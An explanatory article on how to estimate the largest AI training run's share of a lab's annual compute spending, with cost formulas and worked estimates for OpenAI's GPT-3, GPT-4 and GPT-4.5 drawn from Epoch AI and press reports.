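# The largest training run as a fraction of an AI lab's annual compute spending

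## What the fraction measures and how a training run is priced

The largest-run share is the fraction of an AI lab's yearly spending on compute (computing power) that goes into its most expensive training run. AI labs are the companies and institutes that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, by repeatedly adjusting them against a huge body of text and other data. It takes specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, working in parallel for weeks or months. Some labs rent these chips from cloud companies, and others use chips that they or their parent companies own. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI,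 a research institute that tracks the industry.

A single training run accounts for only part of that money. Calculating the fraction requires the cost of the run and the lab's annual compute spending, and both are harder to determine than they seem.

### What a lab buys computing for

The final training run is the run that directly produces a released model. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and then post-training, in which the lab turns the model into a usable assistant. Post-training uses both worked examples and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. The final run does not include the trial runs used to prepare for it.

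Those trial runs are the lab's experiments. Labs also use existing models to write training material, called synthetic data, and they train some models that they never release. Final runs, experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models together make up development compute, which Epoch AI calls R&D compute. Most of the rest of the bill is inference compute, which is used to run finished models for customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes that labs measure how they divide their compute, also lists inference inside the lab by AI agents that write code and do research. This use belongs with development because its purpose is to build models, though a lab may well put it somewhere else in its accounts. The paper expects that labs already track all of these uses closely for planning, but outsiders mostly have to guess.

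Two smaller developers have shared records that show roughly what the experiments consist of. Kyutai, an open-science lab, gave outside researchers its training logs for Moshi, a speech model with 7 billion parameters that took nine months to develop. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,534 training runs by purpose in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*. Designing the model and tuning its settings took 71 percent of the compute, including work on ideas that Kyutai later dropped. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14 percent. Another 11 percent went to safety analyses and ablations, which are runs that change or remove one component to find out what it contributed. Training the final models took less than 4 percent.

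Much of the imbalance seems to be because Moshi was a new kind of product. The full cost of its main model was about 40 times that of the final run, compared with about 6.5 times for the ordinary text model it was built on.

Olmo 3, a family of text models from the Allen Institute for AI, is closer to what the big labs build. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million GPU-hours of work on it in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (a GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour). The final runs took 1.49 million of those, or 18 percent. Preparation took 68.5 percent of the compute at the pre-training stage and more than 91 percent at every post-training stage, because the final post-training runs are small and the team tried many variants of each. The 18 percent leaves out 4.9 million GPU-hours of synthetic data generation on a weaker kind of chip. Measured by carbon emissions, a rough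 way to compare work on the two kinds of chip, the final runs make up about 16 percent of the total including that work.

Researchers used to assume that much less compute went into preparing for the final run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) put total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2, whereas the multiple for Olmo 3 is 5.6. They based their range on limited evidence, namely a remark by the developers of Meta's OPT-175B that the total was roughly double the largest run, and some published figures on smaller versions of other models.

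### Two fractions that are easy to confuse

Two different quantities circulate as "the share that goes to training":

- largest-run share = cost of the largest run ÷ total compute spending
- final-run share of development compute = cost of all final runs ÷ development compute

A lab's final-run share of development compute is at least as large as its largest-run share for the same year, and usually much larger, because the numerator includes every final run and the denominator excludes inference. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion a year on compute, with $2 billion going to inference and $3 billion to development. Its final runs cost $450 million in total, and the largest cost $225 million. Its final-run share of development compute is 15 percent ($450 million of $3 billion), while its largest-run share is 4.5 percent ($225 million of $5 billion).

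Suppose final training runs take 15 percent of development compute spending. Converting that to the largest run's share of the total compute bill requires knowing how much of the final-run money went to that run (here half) and how much of the bill was development (here 60 percent). The result is 15 percent × 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.5 percent. For real labs, the two conversion figures are often as uncertain as the share being converted.

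Most published figures are final-run shares of development compute, including the estimate of roughly 10 percent for OpenAI in 2024 and the 18 percent for Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 model that used the most compute, the 32-billion-parameter version that reasons at length before it answers, took about 1.22 million GPU-hours from start to finish, or 14.6 percent of the 8.34 million GPU-hours of development compute. The largest run's share of the institute's total compute spending would be lower still, because that total also includes the cost of serving models to users.

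A third ratio, the "largest model share", has a confusingly similar name. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses it for the largest model's share of the compute used to train all of a year's notable models, across the whole industry. By this measure, GPT-3 accounted for 46 percent in 2020 and Google's Minerva for 15 percent in 2022. The ratio measures how concentrated the industry is. It excludes experiments and inference, so it provides very little information about any one lab's budget.

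The fraction matters for forecasting, competition and regulation. Total compute is easier to project than the size of any one run, so forecasters project the total and then take a share of it. Kumar and Manning assume that 40 percent of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes to training released models, and they assign the largest model a share of that. When they checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, they let this share range from 5 to 50 percent, which makes the predicted size of the largest run vary tenfold. The fraction also affects how cheaply a competitor can catch up. Denain and Wu (2026) argue in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that if most of the money goes to finding out what works, a company that learns the answers from papers, rumors or a rival model's outputs could repeat the result for much less than the original cost. Finally, some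 rules count only the compute used to train a single model. The EU AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a lab can spend heavily on experiments without bringing any one model closer to that threshold.

### Pricing a run

Labs rarely publish what a run cost, so outsiders calculate it. One way starts from the amount of arithmetic. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts a run's total at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 10^26 FLOP. The price is then:

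cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The peak is the chip's maximum speed according to its manufacturer. Utilization, often called MFU, is the share of that speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Multiplying by 3,600 converts work per second to work per hour. The product in parentheses is therefore the work one chip does in an hour, and dividing the run's FLOP by it gives GPU-hours.

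The invented lab's largest run uses 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia H100s, each of which peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second at the usual 16-bit precision. At 25 percent utilization, one chip does 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, so the run needs about 112 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $225 million.

The estimated cost of a run depends heavily on utilization and price. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00. The example run would cost $120 million at the highest utilization and lowest price, and $560 million at the lowest utilization and highest price. Both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at once, so Denain and Wu draw the inputs at random 50,000 times and report the spread of results. In each draw, they apply one utilization figure and one price to all the models because they regard both as mostly conditions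 of the market and the period. An error in either therefore does not average out over several models.

Reinforcement learning needs its own, much lower utilization figure. The model has to write out long attempts at each task before it can learn from them, and writing uses chips inefficiently. Morrison and colleagues found that the chips doing the learning in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning sat idle about 75 percent of the time, waiting for attempts to arrive. Denain and Wu give a range of 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, so the right figure is still unsettled. If a tenth of the FLOP in the example went to reinforcement learning at 5 percent utilization, that tenth would cost $112 million and the whole run about $315 million. Estimates for recent reasoning models, which rely heavily on this stage, should therefore have wider error bars than estimates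 for GPT-3.

The other way to price a run skips the arithmetic and starts from the cluster, the set of linked chips that did the work:

cost = chips × days × 24 × price per GPU-hour

A cluster of 50,000 chips running for 94 days also comes to about 112 million GPU-hours, so the two formulas agree on the example. The choice between them depends on which inputs are better known. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence on the cluster, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, than on the number of FLOP. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The high ends of these ranges give a cost about nine times that of the low ends.

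The price per GPU-hour is the only input that anyone can look up, but it depends on when and how the lab bought. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Large labs sign multi-year contracts and get discounts. For Anthropic in 2024, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour, partly because Anthropic also uses cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. To measure such mixed fleets in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI compares each chip's maximum number of 8-bit operations per second with the H100's.

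### Rental cost and amortized cost

Both formulas estimate what the run would cost if the lab rented every GPU-hour at market rates. The cost is different for a lab that owns its chips. Cottier and colleagues developed a method for that case, and many of the cost figures since quoted for GPT-4 and its contemporaries are based on it.

They start from the purchase price of a chip together with its share of the server and the network. They then let that value fall by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the pace at which newer chips were offering more computation per dollar, so that a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after one year. The amortized cost of a run is the value that the chips lose while it lasts, plus the electricity:

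amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 + energy

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, to convert orders of magnitude into a yearly rate of loss. Suppose the invented lab bought its chips a year before the run for $40,000 each, including server and network. Each chip is worth about $29,000 when the run begins and loses $1.07 of value an hour. Electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds roughly 8 cents an hour. The run costs about $130 million this way, compared with $225 million if the lab rented the chips.

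The gap in the example is typical. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on rental prices were, on average, about twice the amortized costs. They preferred the amortized figure because big developers usually own their chips or have private deals. They estimated that GPT-4 had an amortized cost of $40 million and that the hardware it trained on cost $800 million to buy. A newspaper could fairly report either number as "the cost of GPT-4", even though the second is 20 times the first.

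The amortized method may underestimate costs. Cottier and colleagues could check it against two models with known costs. OPT-175B's logbook implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with an amortized estimate of $0.7 million and a rental estimate of $1.5 million. The final run of BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, seems to have cost about $1.2 million, compared with an amortized estimate of $0.8 million and a rental estimate of $2 million. Two small models from 2022 are weak evidence, but they give no reason to treat the amortized figure as the true cost and the rental figure as inflated.

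The two measures can also diverge. At the method's rate of decline, an H100 from September 2022 would have lost nearly three quarters of its value by September 2026. But 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported from the trading platform Ornn's data that an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour that month, up about 22 percent in four weeks, because companies that could not get newer chips were renting older ones. By late November, there was a sudden surplus of servers and rents were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

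Using the same measure in the numerator and denominator matters more than which of the two is chosen. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so the run should also be priced at rental rates. Dividing a run's amortized cost by a cloud bill would roughly halve the fraction only because the two were priced differently.

### The bill to divide by

When a lab rents cloud chips at a flat hourly rate, the largest run's share of spending equals its share of the chip-time. At $2 per chip-hour, the invented lab's $5 billion pays for about 285,000 chips running around the clock for a year. Its largest run used 50,000 chips for 94 days, or 4.5 percent of that chip-time.

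Companies that build their own data centers instead publish capital expenditure, which is what they spent in a year on buildings and equipment that will last several years. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the $38 billion is spread evenly over five years, ignoring interest, a year's use of the site costs about $8.5 billion, including operating costs. A $500 million run is 5.9 percent of that annual cost and 1.3 percent of the up-front cost. Five years may be too short, since CoreWeave, a cloud company, has signed contracts into 2029 for Nvidia chips that date from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. A parent company's capital expenditure is also too large a denominator because its chips are used for much work unrelated to its AI lab,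 such as choosing advertisements.

A lab's cloud bill can leave out some of the computing used to run its models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to the labs' models from their own data centers. Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales, so its bill includes it, but OpenAI's bill omits the computing behind Microsoft's sales because OpenAI did not pay for it. According to Epoch AI, the way it treats such sales changes its estimates of the labs' compute by perhaps 10 to 25 percent.

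Timing is a bigger problem. A lab pays for a run months before it releases the model, so the models released in a calendar year don't match that year's spending. Denain and Wu shift the window by a quarter, comparing what MiniMax, a Chinese lab, spent from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. The one-quarter lag is a rule of thumb, but the choice of lag matters because spending is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At fourfold a year, spending grows by about 40 percent each quarter, so an error of one quarter changes the share by about as much. Growth also lowers the share in a way that shifting the window can't correct, because this year's spending already includes experiments for next year's larger model.

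Final runs take a larger share of a lab's development FLOP than of its development dollars. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, since chips stand idle between jobs, jobs fail and people stop to debug. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations. If the invented lab's other development work achieved half the utilization of its final runs, those runs would take 15 percent of the development money and 26 percent of the development FLOP. Morrison and colleagues cite the same point but mistakenly conclude that the share of final runs would be even smaller in FLOP. A forecaster who applies a dollar share directly to a lab's total FLOP will tend to underestimate the largest run.

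## OpenAI from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI did most of GPT-4's training in 2022, the earliest year with published figures for both the largest run and total compute spending. The run's estimated share of that year's spending is between 10 and 24 percent, depending mostly on which estimate of GPT-4's cost is used. For 2020, the cost of training GPT-3 is fairly clear, but a figure for total compute spending is missing. That figure is also missing for 2023, and OpenAI did not follow GPT-4 with anything larger that year.

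### GPT-3 and the missing bill for 2020

GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives its training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. That agrees with the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per training token, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

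OpenAI did not publish the cost of training GPT-3. Lambda, a GPU rental company, suggested in 2020 that the run had cost over $4.6 million, according to Meyer (2024) in Fortune. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips. If each chip sustained 28 trillion operations a second, about 22 percent of its peak, the run needed 3.1 million GPU-hours, which would cost $4.7 million at $1.50 an hour.

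The amortized cost was probably less than half of that. Cottier and colleagues estimated the hardware cost of developing GPT-3, including experiments, at $4 million. Their median ratio of total development compute to final-run compute was 2.2, which implies a cost of about $1.8 million for the final run.

OpenAI's compute bill for 2020 is much harder to determine. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits have to make their tax returns public. The return for 2018, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, lists $30.6 million for cloud computing out of $51.5 million in total expenses, or 59 percent. But in 2019 OpenAI moved its research into a company, OpenAI LP, whose accounts are private. The nonprofit's expenses fell to $3.3 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

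The nonprofit filed a tax return for 2020, but it can't be used to work out the lab's annual compute spending because it leaves out OpenAI LP's expenses. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* describes GPT-3 as one of the nonprofit's achievements that year, made through its control of OpenAI LP. The only cloud computing it lists is $51,337 worth, all donated. Total expenses were $13.0 million, including a $10 million grant to UBI Charitable. Dividing GPT-3's cost by those expenses would give 35 percent, which is meaningless as a share of the lab's compute spending.

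Microsoft's investment in OpenAI sets only a very loose ceiling on the lab's compute spending. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, according to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the first billion as cash when Fortune (2019) covered the deal, so some of it could have gone to salaries or stayed in the bank. If it had consisted of credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, OpenAI would have had to spend it on computing.

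Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that computing had cost roughly $30 million in 2017, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). OpenAI can't have paid that much in 2017, because its total expenses that year were $28.7 million, including $15.8 million for staff. Brockman may have meant 2018, for which the tax return shows almost exactly that amount for computing.

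He may also have been valuing the computing at list price. For a project to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 million for $60 million worth of Azure computing under a deal that began in 2016, according to Sherwood News. In August 2017 Altman wrote to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that OpenAI needed far more, perhaps $300 million at list prices. Nadella testified that by 2018, with OpenAI's bills rising, Microsoft was no longer willing to treat the discount as a marketing expense. So OpenAI probably paid closer to market rates by the time it trained GPT-3, but none of this evidence gives the actual price. If OpenAI still had a sixfold discount, dividing the training run's list price by what OpenAI actually paid for computing that year would make the share six times too high.

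There is no sound figure for OpenAI's compute spending in 2020, so the best option is to estimate a range from the years on either side. OpenAI's losses doubled to $540 million in 2022, according to a report by The Information that SiliconANGLE (2023) summarized, so the company lost about $270 million in 2021. It had little revenue then, so its total expenses were probably not much higher than its loss. Compute made up 59 percent of expenses in 2018, and compute and data together made up about 76 percent in 2022. Applying those two percentages to $270 million gives a compute bill of $160 million to $210 million for 2021.

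OpenAI therefore probably spent between about $31 million and $210 million on compute in 2020. At Lambda's price, GPT-3 would be 15 percent of the lower figure and 2 percent of the higher one. If spending grew at a steady rate from 2018 to 2021, it was around $100 million in 2020, and GPT-3's share was just under 5 percent. This estimate is interpolated from a tax return and a rumor about losses, so the difference between it and the 2022 figure is not reliable evidence of a trend. OpenAI may also have done part of the training in 2019, when it presumably spent less on compute.

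### Why GPT-4 has several prices

Three figures for the cost of training GPT-4 are widely cited. Cottier and colleagues put the amortized cost at $40 million. The 2024 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, estimated about $78 million from cloud rental prices. When asked at an MIT event in April 2023 whether the training had cost $100 million, Altman said it had cost more than that, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

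The first two figures differ by about a factor of two, the usual gap between amortized and rental costs. Part of the gap exists because a cloud company's prices also cover the data center building, the people who maintain it and the owner's profit, which the amortized figure leaves out.

Altman's number is harder to interpret because he did not elaborate. He might have meant the final run alone, at whatever rate OpenAI paid Microsoft, or equally the whole project. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for all of GPT-4's development, including experiments, had an amortized cost of $90 million. Across the four models for which they made such estimates, hardware was 47 to 64 percent of the full development cost, and most of the rest went to research staff and their equity. At those proportions, the whole GPT-4 project cost roughly $140 million to $190 million. Altman's "more than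 $100 million" is consistent with that range, so it doesn't show that the estimates for the final run are too low.

The denominator is OpenAI's spending in 2022. Fortune reported in January 2023, as quoted by Futurism, that the company spent $544.5 million that year. Computing and data together accounted for $416.45 million of this, staff for $89.31 million and other operating costs for the remaining $38.75 million. The $540 million loss that The Information reported a few months later roughly supports this total, but a company with any revenue should lose less than it spends, so at least one of the figures must be slightly off. Some of Fortune's numbers may also have been projections, because it published them within weeks of the year's end.

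Dividing each price by $416 million gives the following:

| Cost of GPT-4 | What the figure covers | Share of 2022 spending on computing and data |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Final run, amortized hardware and energy | 10% |
| $78 million | Final run at cloud rental prices | 19% |
| More than $100 million | Unspecified (Altman) | More than 24% |

The definition of the numerator therefore changes the fraction by a factor of about 2.4, even before accounting for uncertainty in the denominator. The training cluster's $800 million purchase price can't serve as the numerator. OpenAI rented the cluster from Microsoft, and the price is almost twice what OpenAI spent on computing and data that year.

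The 19 percent figure is the best of the three because OpenAI rented its compute. The 24 percent figure is a minimum if Altman meant the final run, but it is probably too high if he meant the whole project.

### How far the 2022 figure could be off

The 19 percent figure could still be too high or too low. Fortune's category combines data and computing, and Fortune did not give the split. If data accounted for a tenth of the spending, the compute bill was $375 million and the share rises to 21 percent. If data accounted for a fifth, the share rises to 23 percent.

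Timing also lowers GPT-4's share of 2022 spending. According to OpenAI's documentation, the model finished training in August 2022, although work on its safety and behavior continued until its release in March 2023. The calendar year therefore includes four months of spending after the main run ended. If OpenAI's compute spending doubled from 2021 to 2022, as its losses did, it spent about $330 million on compute in the twelve months ending in August 2022, and GPT-4 would be 24 percent of that. Some of the run may also have taken place in 2021, which would lower the share for calendar 2022. If a quarter of the cost fell in 2021, for example, that share would be 14 percent.

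The most serious unknown is the price OpenAI paid. A discount on everything it rented would already be reflected in the $416 million of spending, but not in the $78 million estimate for the run, which is based on public prices. If Microsoft charged OpenAI a third less than the market rate, the run cost $52 million and its share falls to 12 or 13 percent. The 2016 discount was far larger, though Microsoft's later attitude makes another that large seem unlikely. A reasonable estimate is that GPT-4 took about a fifth of OpenAI's compute spending in 2022, but the evidence is consistent with anything from a tenth to a quarter.

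GPT-4's final training run cost about a fifth of OpenAI's 2022 bill for computing and data. That share suggests that OpenAI did much less preparation for GPT-4, relative to the size of the run, than the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3. If development took 2.2 times as much compute as the final run, it cost about $172 million at rental prices, or 41 percent of the bill, which leaves plenty of money for other work, such as the image generator DALL-E 2. At Olmo 3's multiple of 5.6, development would have cost $437 million, more than the entire bill. This is not proof, because OpenAI could have spread the work over two years or paid much less than market rates.

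Serving customers was also still a minor expense. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so it ran for only about a month of that year. Dylan Patel, chief analyst at the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in April 2023 that ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run. Even at that rate, which is probably too high for its first weeks, it would have added only $22 million to the 2022 bill, or 5 percent. OpenAI was also already selling software developers access to its models, and nobody has published what that cost the company to provide. Still, most of the 2022 bill must have gone to development, so the largest-run share for that year is not far below GPT-4's share of development compute.

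### 2023: a bigger bill and no bigger run

ChatGPT changed this within months, passing 100 million users two months after its release. At Patel's estimate of $700,000 a day, running it for a full year would cost about $255 million, more than three times the rental cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's largest training run to that point. His estimate covers ChatGPT alone and dates from the month after GPT-4's release, so it probably understates what OpenAI spent on inference in all of 2023. Demand kept growing, and by August OpenAI was reportedly earning $80 million a month (Taylor, 2023, *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*).

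No reliable dollar figure for OpenAI's total compute spending in 2023 is public, but the company later disclosed its data center power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the 0.2 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for the end of 2023 into about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At $2 an hour each, that many would cost $1.75 billion a year. But OpenAI had fewer chips for most of 2023. If its computing power grew fourfold over the year, as it did in both 2024 and 2025, it averaged about 54,000 H100-equivalents, which cost about $950 million at the same rate.

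That is probably too low, because OpenAI would have been using many older chips in 2023, and these tend to cost more for the same amount of computing. A cruder method, which assumes that spending grew at a constant rate from $416 million in 2022 to roughly $7 billion in 2024, gives a higher figure of $1.7 billion for 2023. A total between $1 billion and $2 billion seems likely.

OpenAI has not said which final training runs it carried out in 2023 or what they cost, but it released no model larger than GPT-4 until GPT-4.5 in 2025. If none of the 2023 runs cost more than GPT-4's $78 million, the largest accounted for at most 4 to 8 percent of OpenAI's compute spending that year. A run for a later model could have started before the end of the year and exceeded that share, but there is no evidence of one.

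Counting GPT-4 as a 2023 model, because OpenAI released it that March, would give the same 4 to 8 percent. That share is lower than the roughly 19 percent for 2022 only because OpenAI's annual compute spending grew two- to fivefold.

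## OpenAI in 2024: GPT-4.5 against a compute bill of about $7 billion

In 2024, OpenAI trained its first model larger than GPT-4, which it called Orion internally and released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The run cost roughly $390 million, or about 6 percent of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI seems to have spent on compute that year. GPT-4.5 and the smaller final runs of the same period together used about 10 percent of development compute. These figures come from Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, which combines numbers from investor documents with estimates of chip counts, training days and prices. Because the cost of the GPT-4.5 run is uncertain, its share of total compute spending could be anywhere from about 3 to 11 percent.

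GPT-4.5 was expensive to run as well as to train. Fortune (2025) reported that, at launch, OpenAI charged software developers 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, its main model at the time, and had not decided whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 to them. Epoch AI thinks the training run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, so its whole cost falls within one calendar year. Calculating its share of annual compute spending therefore doesn't require shifting the spending window, as it does for GPT-4.

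### The bill

In September 2024 OpenAI was raising money, and journalists at The New York Times and The Information saw the financial documents that it had given to investors. The company expected revenue of $3.7 billion for the year and a loss of $5 billion, not counting pay in the form of equity, and its biggest cost was the computing it rented from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2024). Three lines in the press reports concern compute:

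- $3 billion for training models
- $1.8 billion for inference
- $1 billion for research compute, amortized over "multiple years"

Amortizing a cost spreads it over several years' accounts, so a company that spends $2 billion and amortizes it over two years records $1 billion in each. The $1 billion in OpenAI's documents is therefore probably less than it spent on research compute in 2024, but the reports don't give the amortization period. Epoch AI assumes two years and doubles the figure to $2 billion. It then adds the $3 billion for training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated training from research. The result is $5 billion of development compute and a total bill of $6.8 billion, usually rounded to $7 billion.

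The two-year schedule is a simplification. Epoch AI says in a note to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that the meaning of the research line is unclear, and it also considers a four-year schedule. That would raise research to $4 billion, development compute to $7 billion and the total to $8.8 billion. Without any doubling, development compute is $4 billion and the total is $5.8 billion. There are also cases in between. If OpenAI charged half of each year's research to that year and half to the next, and its research spending tripled from 2023 to 2024, then it spent $1.5 billion on research compute in 2024.

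A leak of OpenAI's audited accounts makes the four-year version look unlikely. The journalist Ed Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI recorded $7.81 billion of research and development costs in 2024, and the Financial Times verified the documents. That amount has to cover researchers' pay and training data as well as compute. The investor documents projected $700 million for salaries across the company and $500 million for data, according to TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position*, and equity would be an additional expense. If development compute was $5 billion, $2.8 billion is left for all of this, which seems reasonable, but $7 billion would leave $0.8 billion, which seems too little. This assumes that the audited accounts recorded research compute in full when OpenAI spent the money. If they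 also spread it over several years, the four-year version remains possible.

Another worry about the compute bill is that the documents date from September, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. Epoch AI acknowledges this and offers two rough checks. First, OpenAI lost a lot of money on about $3.7 billion of revenue, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion, which fits a compute bill of around $6 billion. Second, spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a margin of about 50 percent on that revenue, which is plausible for a software business. The audited accounts also help, since full-year revenue was $3.7 billion, as OpenAI had projected.

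The Information also reported that OpenAI expected 60 to 80 percent of its spending each year to go to training or running models, as Siegler quotes in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*. Revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of $5 billion imply costs of $8.7 billion, so compute would be $5.2 billion to $7 billion. The three lines add up to $5.8 billion as reported and $6.8 billion with Epoch AI's doubling, and both totals fall within that range. All these numbers come from the same set of documents, so this check only shows that the documents are consistent with one another.

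### The run

Epoch AI has a low and a high value for each of the three inputs to GPT-4.5's cost. The inputs multiply together, so the natural midpoint of each range is the geometric mean, the square root of the low value times the high value:

- chips: √(40,000 × 100,000) ≈ 63,000
- days: √(90 × 165) ≈ 122
- price: √($1.50 × $3.00) ≈ $2.12

cost ≈ 63,000 × 122 × 24 × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Epoch AI's own chart has a rounded $400 million for the run, according to AIgazine, a news site that summarized it.

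The range for the number of chips is the widest of the three. It is based on satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and one outside estimate. But OpenAI may also have used other sites. Glenn Lockwood's notes on GPT-4.5 quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the compute for the model "was not available as part of one cluster" and that the company had to train across several. He may have meant several buildings in Goodyear. If he meant other places, images of Goodyear would not show all the chips, and the count could be too low. It could also be too high, because some of the chips in Arizona may have been doing other work during the run.

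The Wall Street Journal reported a similar cost. According to *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for Orion, each costing around half a billion dollars. The newspaper based this figure on public and private estimates of what a six-month run can cost, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. At $2.12 per GPU-hour, half a billion dollars rents about 54,000 H100s for six months, which is well within Epoch AI's range for the cluster. The two estimates differ mainly in the assumed length of the run. They may also share some of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were known to be independent.

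Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, which it thinks cost around $500 million. The same article mentions "around $200 million" for GPT-4.5's pre-training, but as part of a simplified example about the trade-off between pre-training and post-training. A footnote to that example gives the higher estimate, so the $200 million figure is not a competing estimate.

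### The other final runs

OpenAI released or announced several other models between the spring of 2024 and the end of March 2025, including GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, the video generator Sora Turbo, and the o-series, its first models that reason at length before they answer. There is little evidence about the clusters used to train these models, so Epoch AI estimates ranges for their training FLOP and converts those into dollars.

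The table below repeats the conversion using the geometric mean of each range, a price of $2.12 and an assumed utilization of 30 percent. At that utilization, an H100 performs about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP per hour.

| Models | Epoch AI's range | Midpoint (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^25 | $44 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 × 10^24 to 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^24 | $6 million |
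| Sora Turbo | 1 × 10^24 to 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 | $20 million |
| o-series | 1 to 30% of the compute for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 1.4 × 10^24 | $3 million |
| Others, mostly updates of GPT-4o | 1 to 100% of the compute for GPT-4o | 2.2 × 10^24 | $4 million |

These costs add up to about $80 million. Adding GPT-4.5 brings the total for final runs to $470 million, close to the result of Epoch AI's full simulation. Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6 percent of the $5 billion of development compute, or $480 million.

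GPT-4.5 accounts for more than four fifths of the cost of all the final runs, so the estimates for the other models matter much less. The estimate for Sora Turbo is the most uncertain, with a hundredfold range, but even the top of that range, about $200 million, is only half the central estimate for GPT-4.5.

OpenAI regarded the o-series models as its future, but they cost little to train because each one started from a model that OpenAI had already trained. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so the new reasoning methods expanded post-training from a very small base. Developing those methods took many experiments, but the cost of the experiments appears elsewhere in the bill.

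### Two shares and their ranges

With the central values, the two measures are:

- largest-run share = $390 million ÷ $6.8 billion ≈ 5.7 percent
- final-run share of development compute = $470 million ÷ $5 billion ≈ 9.4 percent

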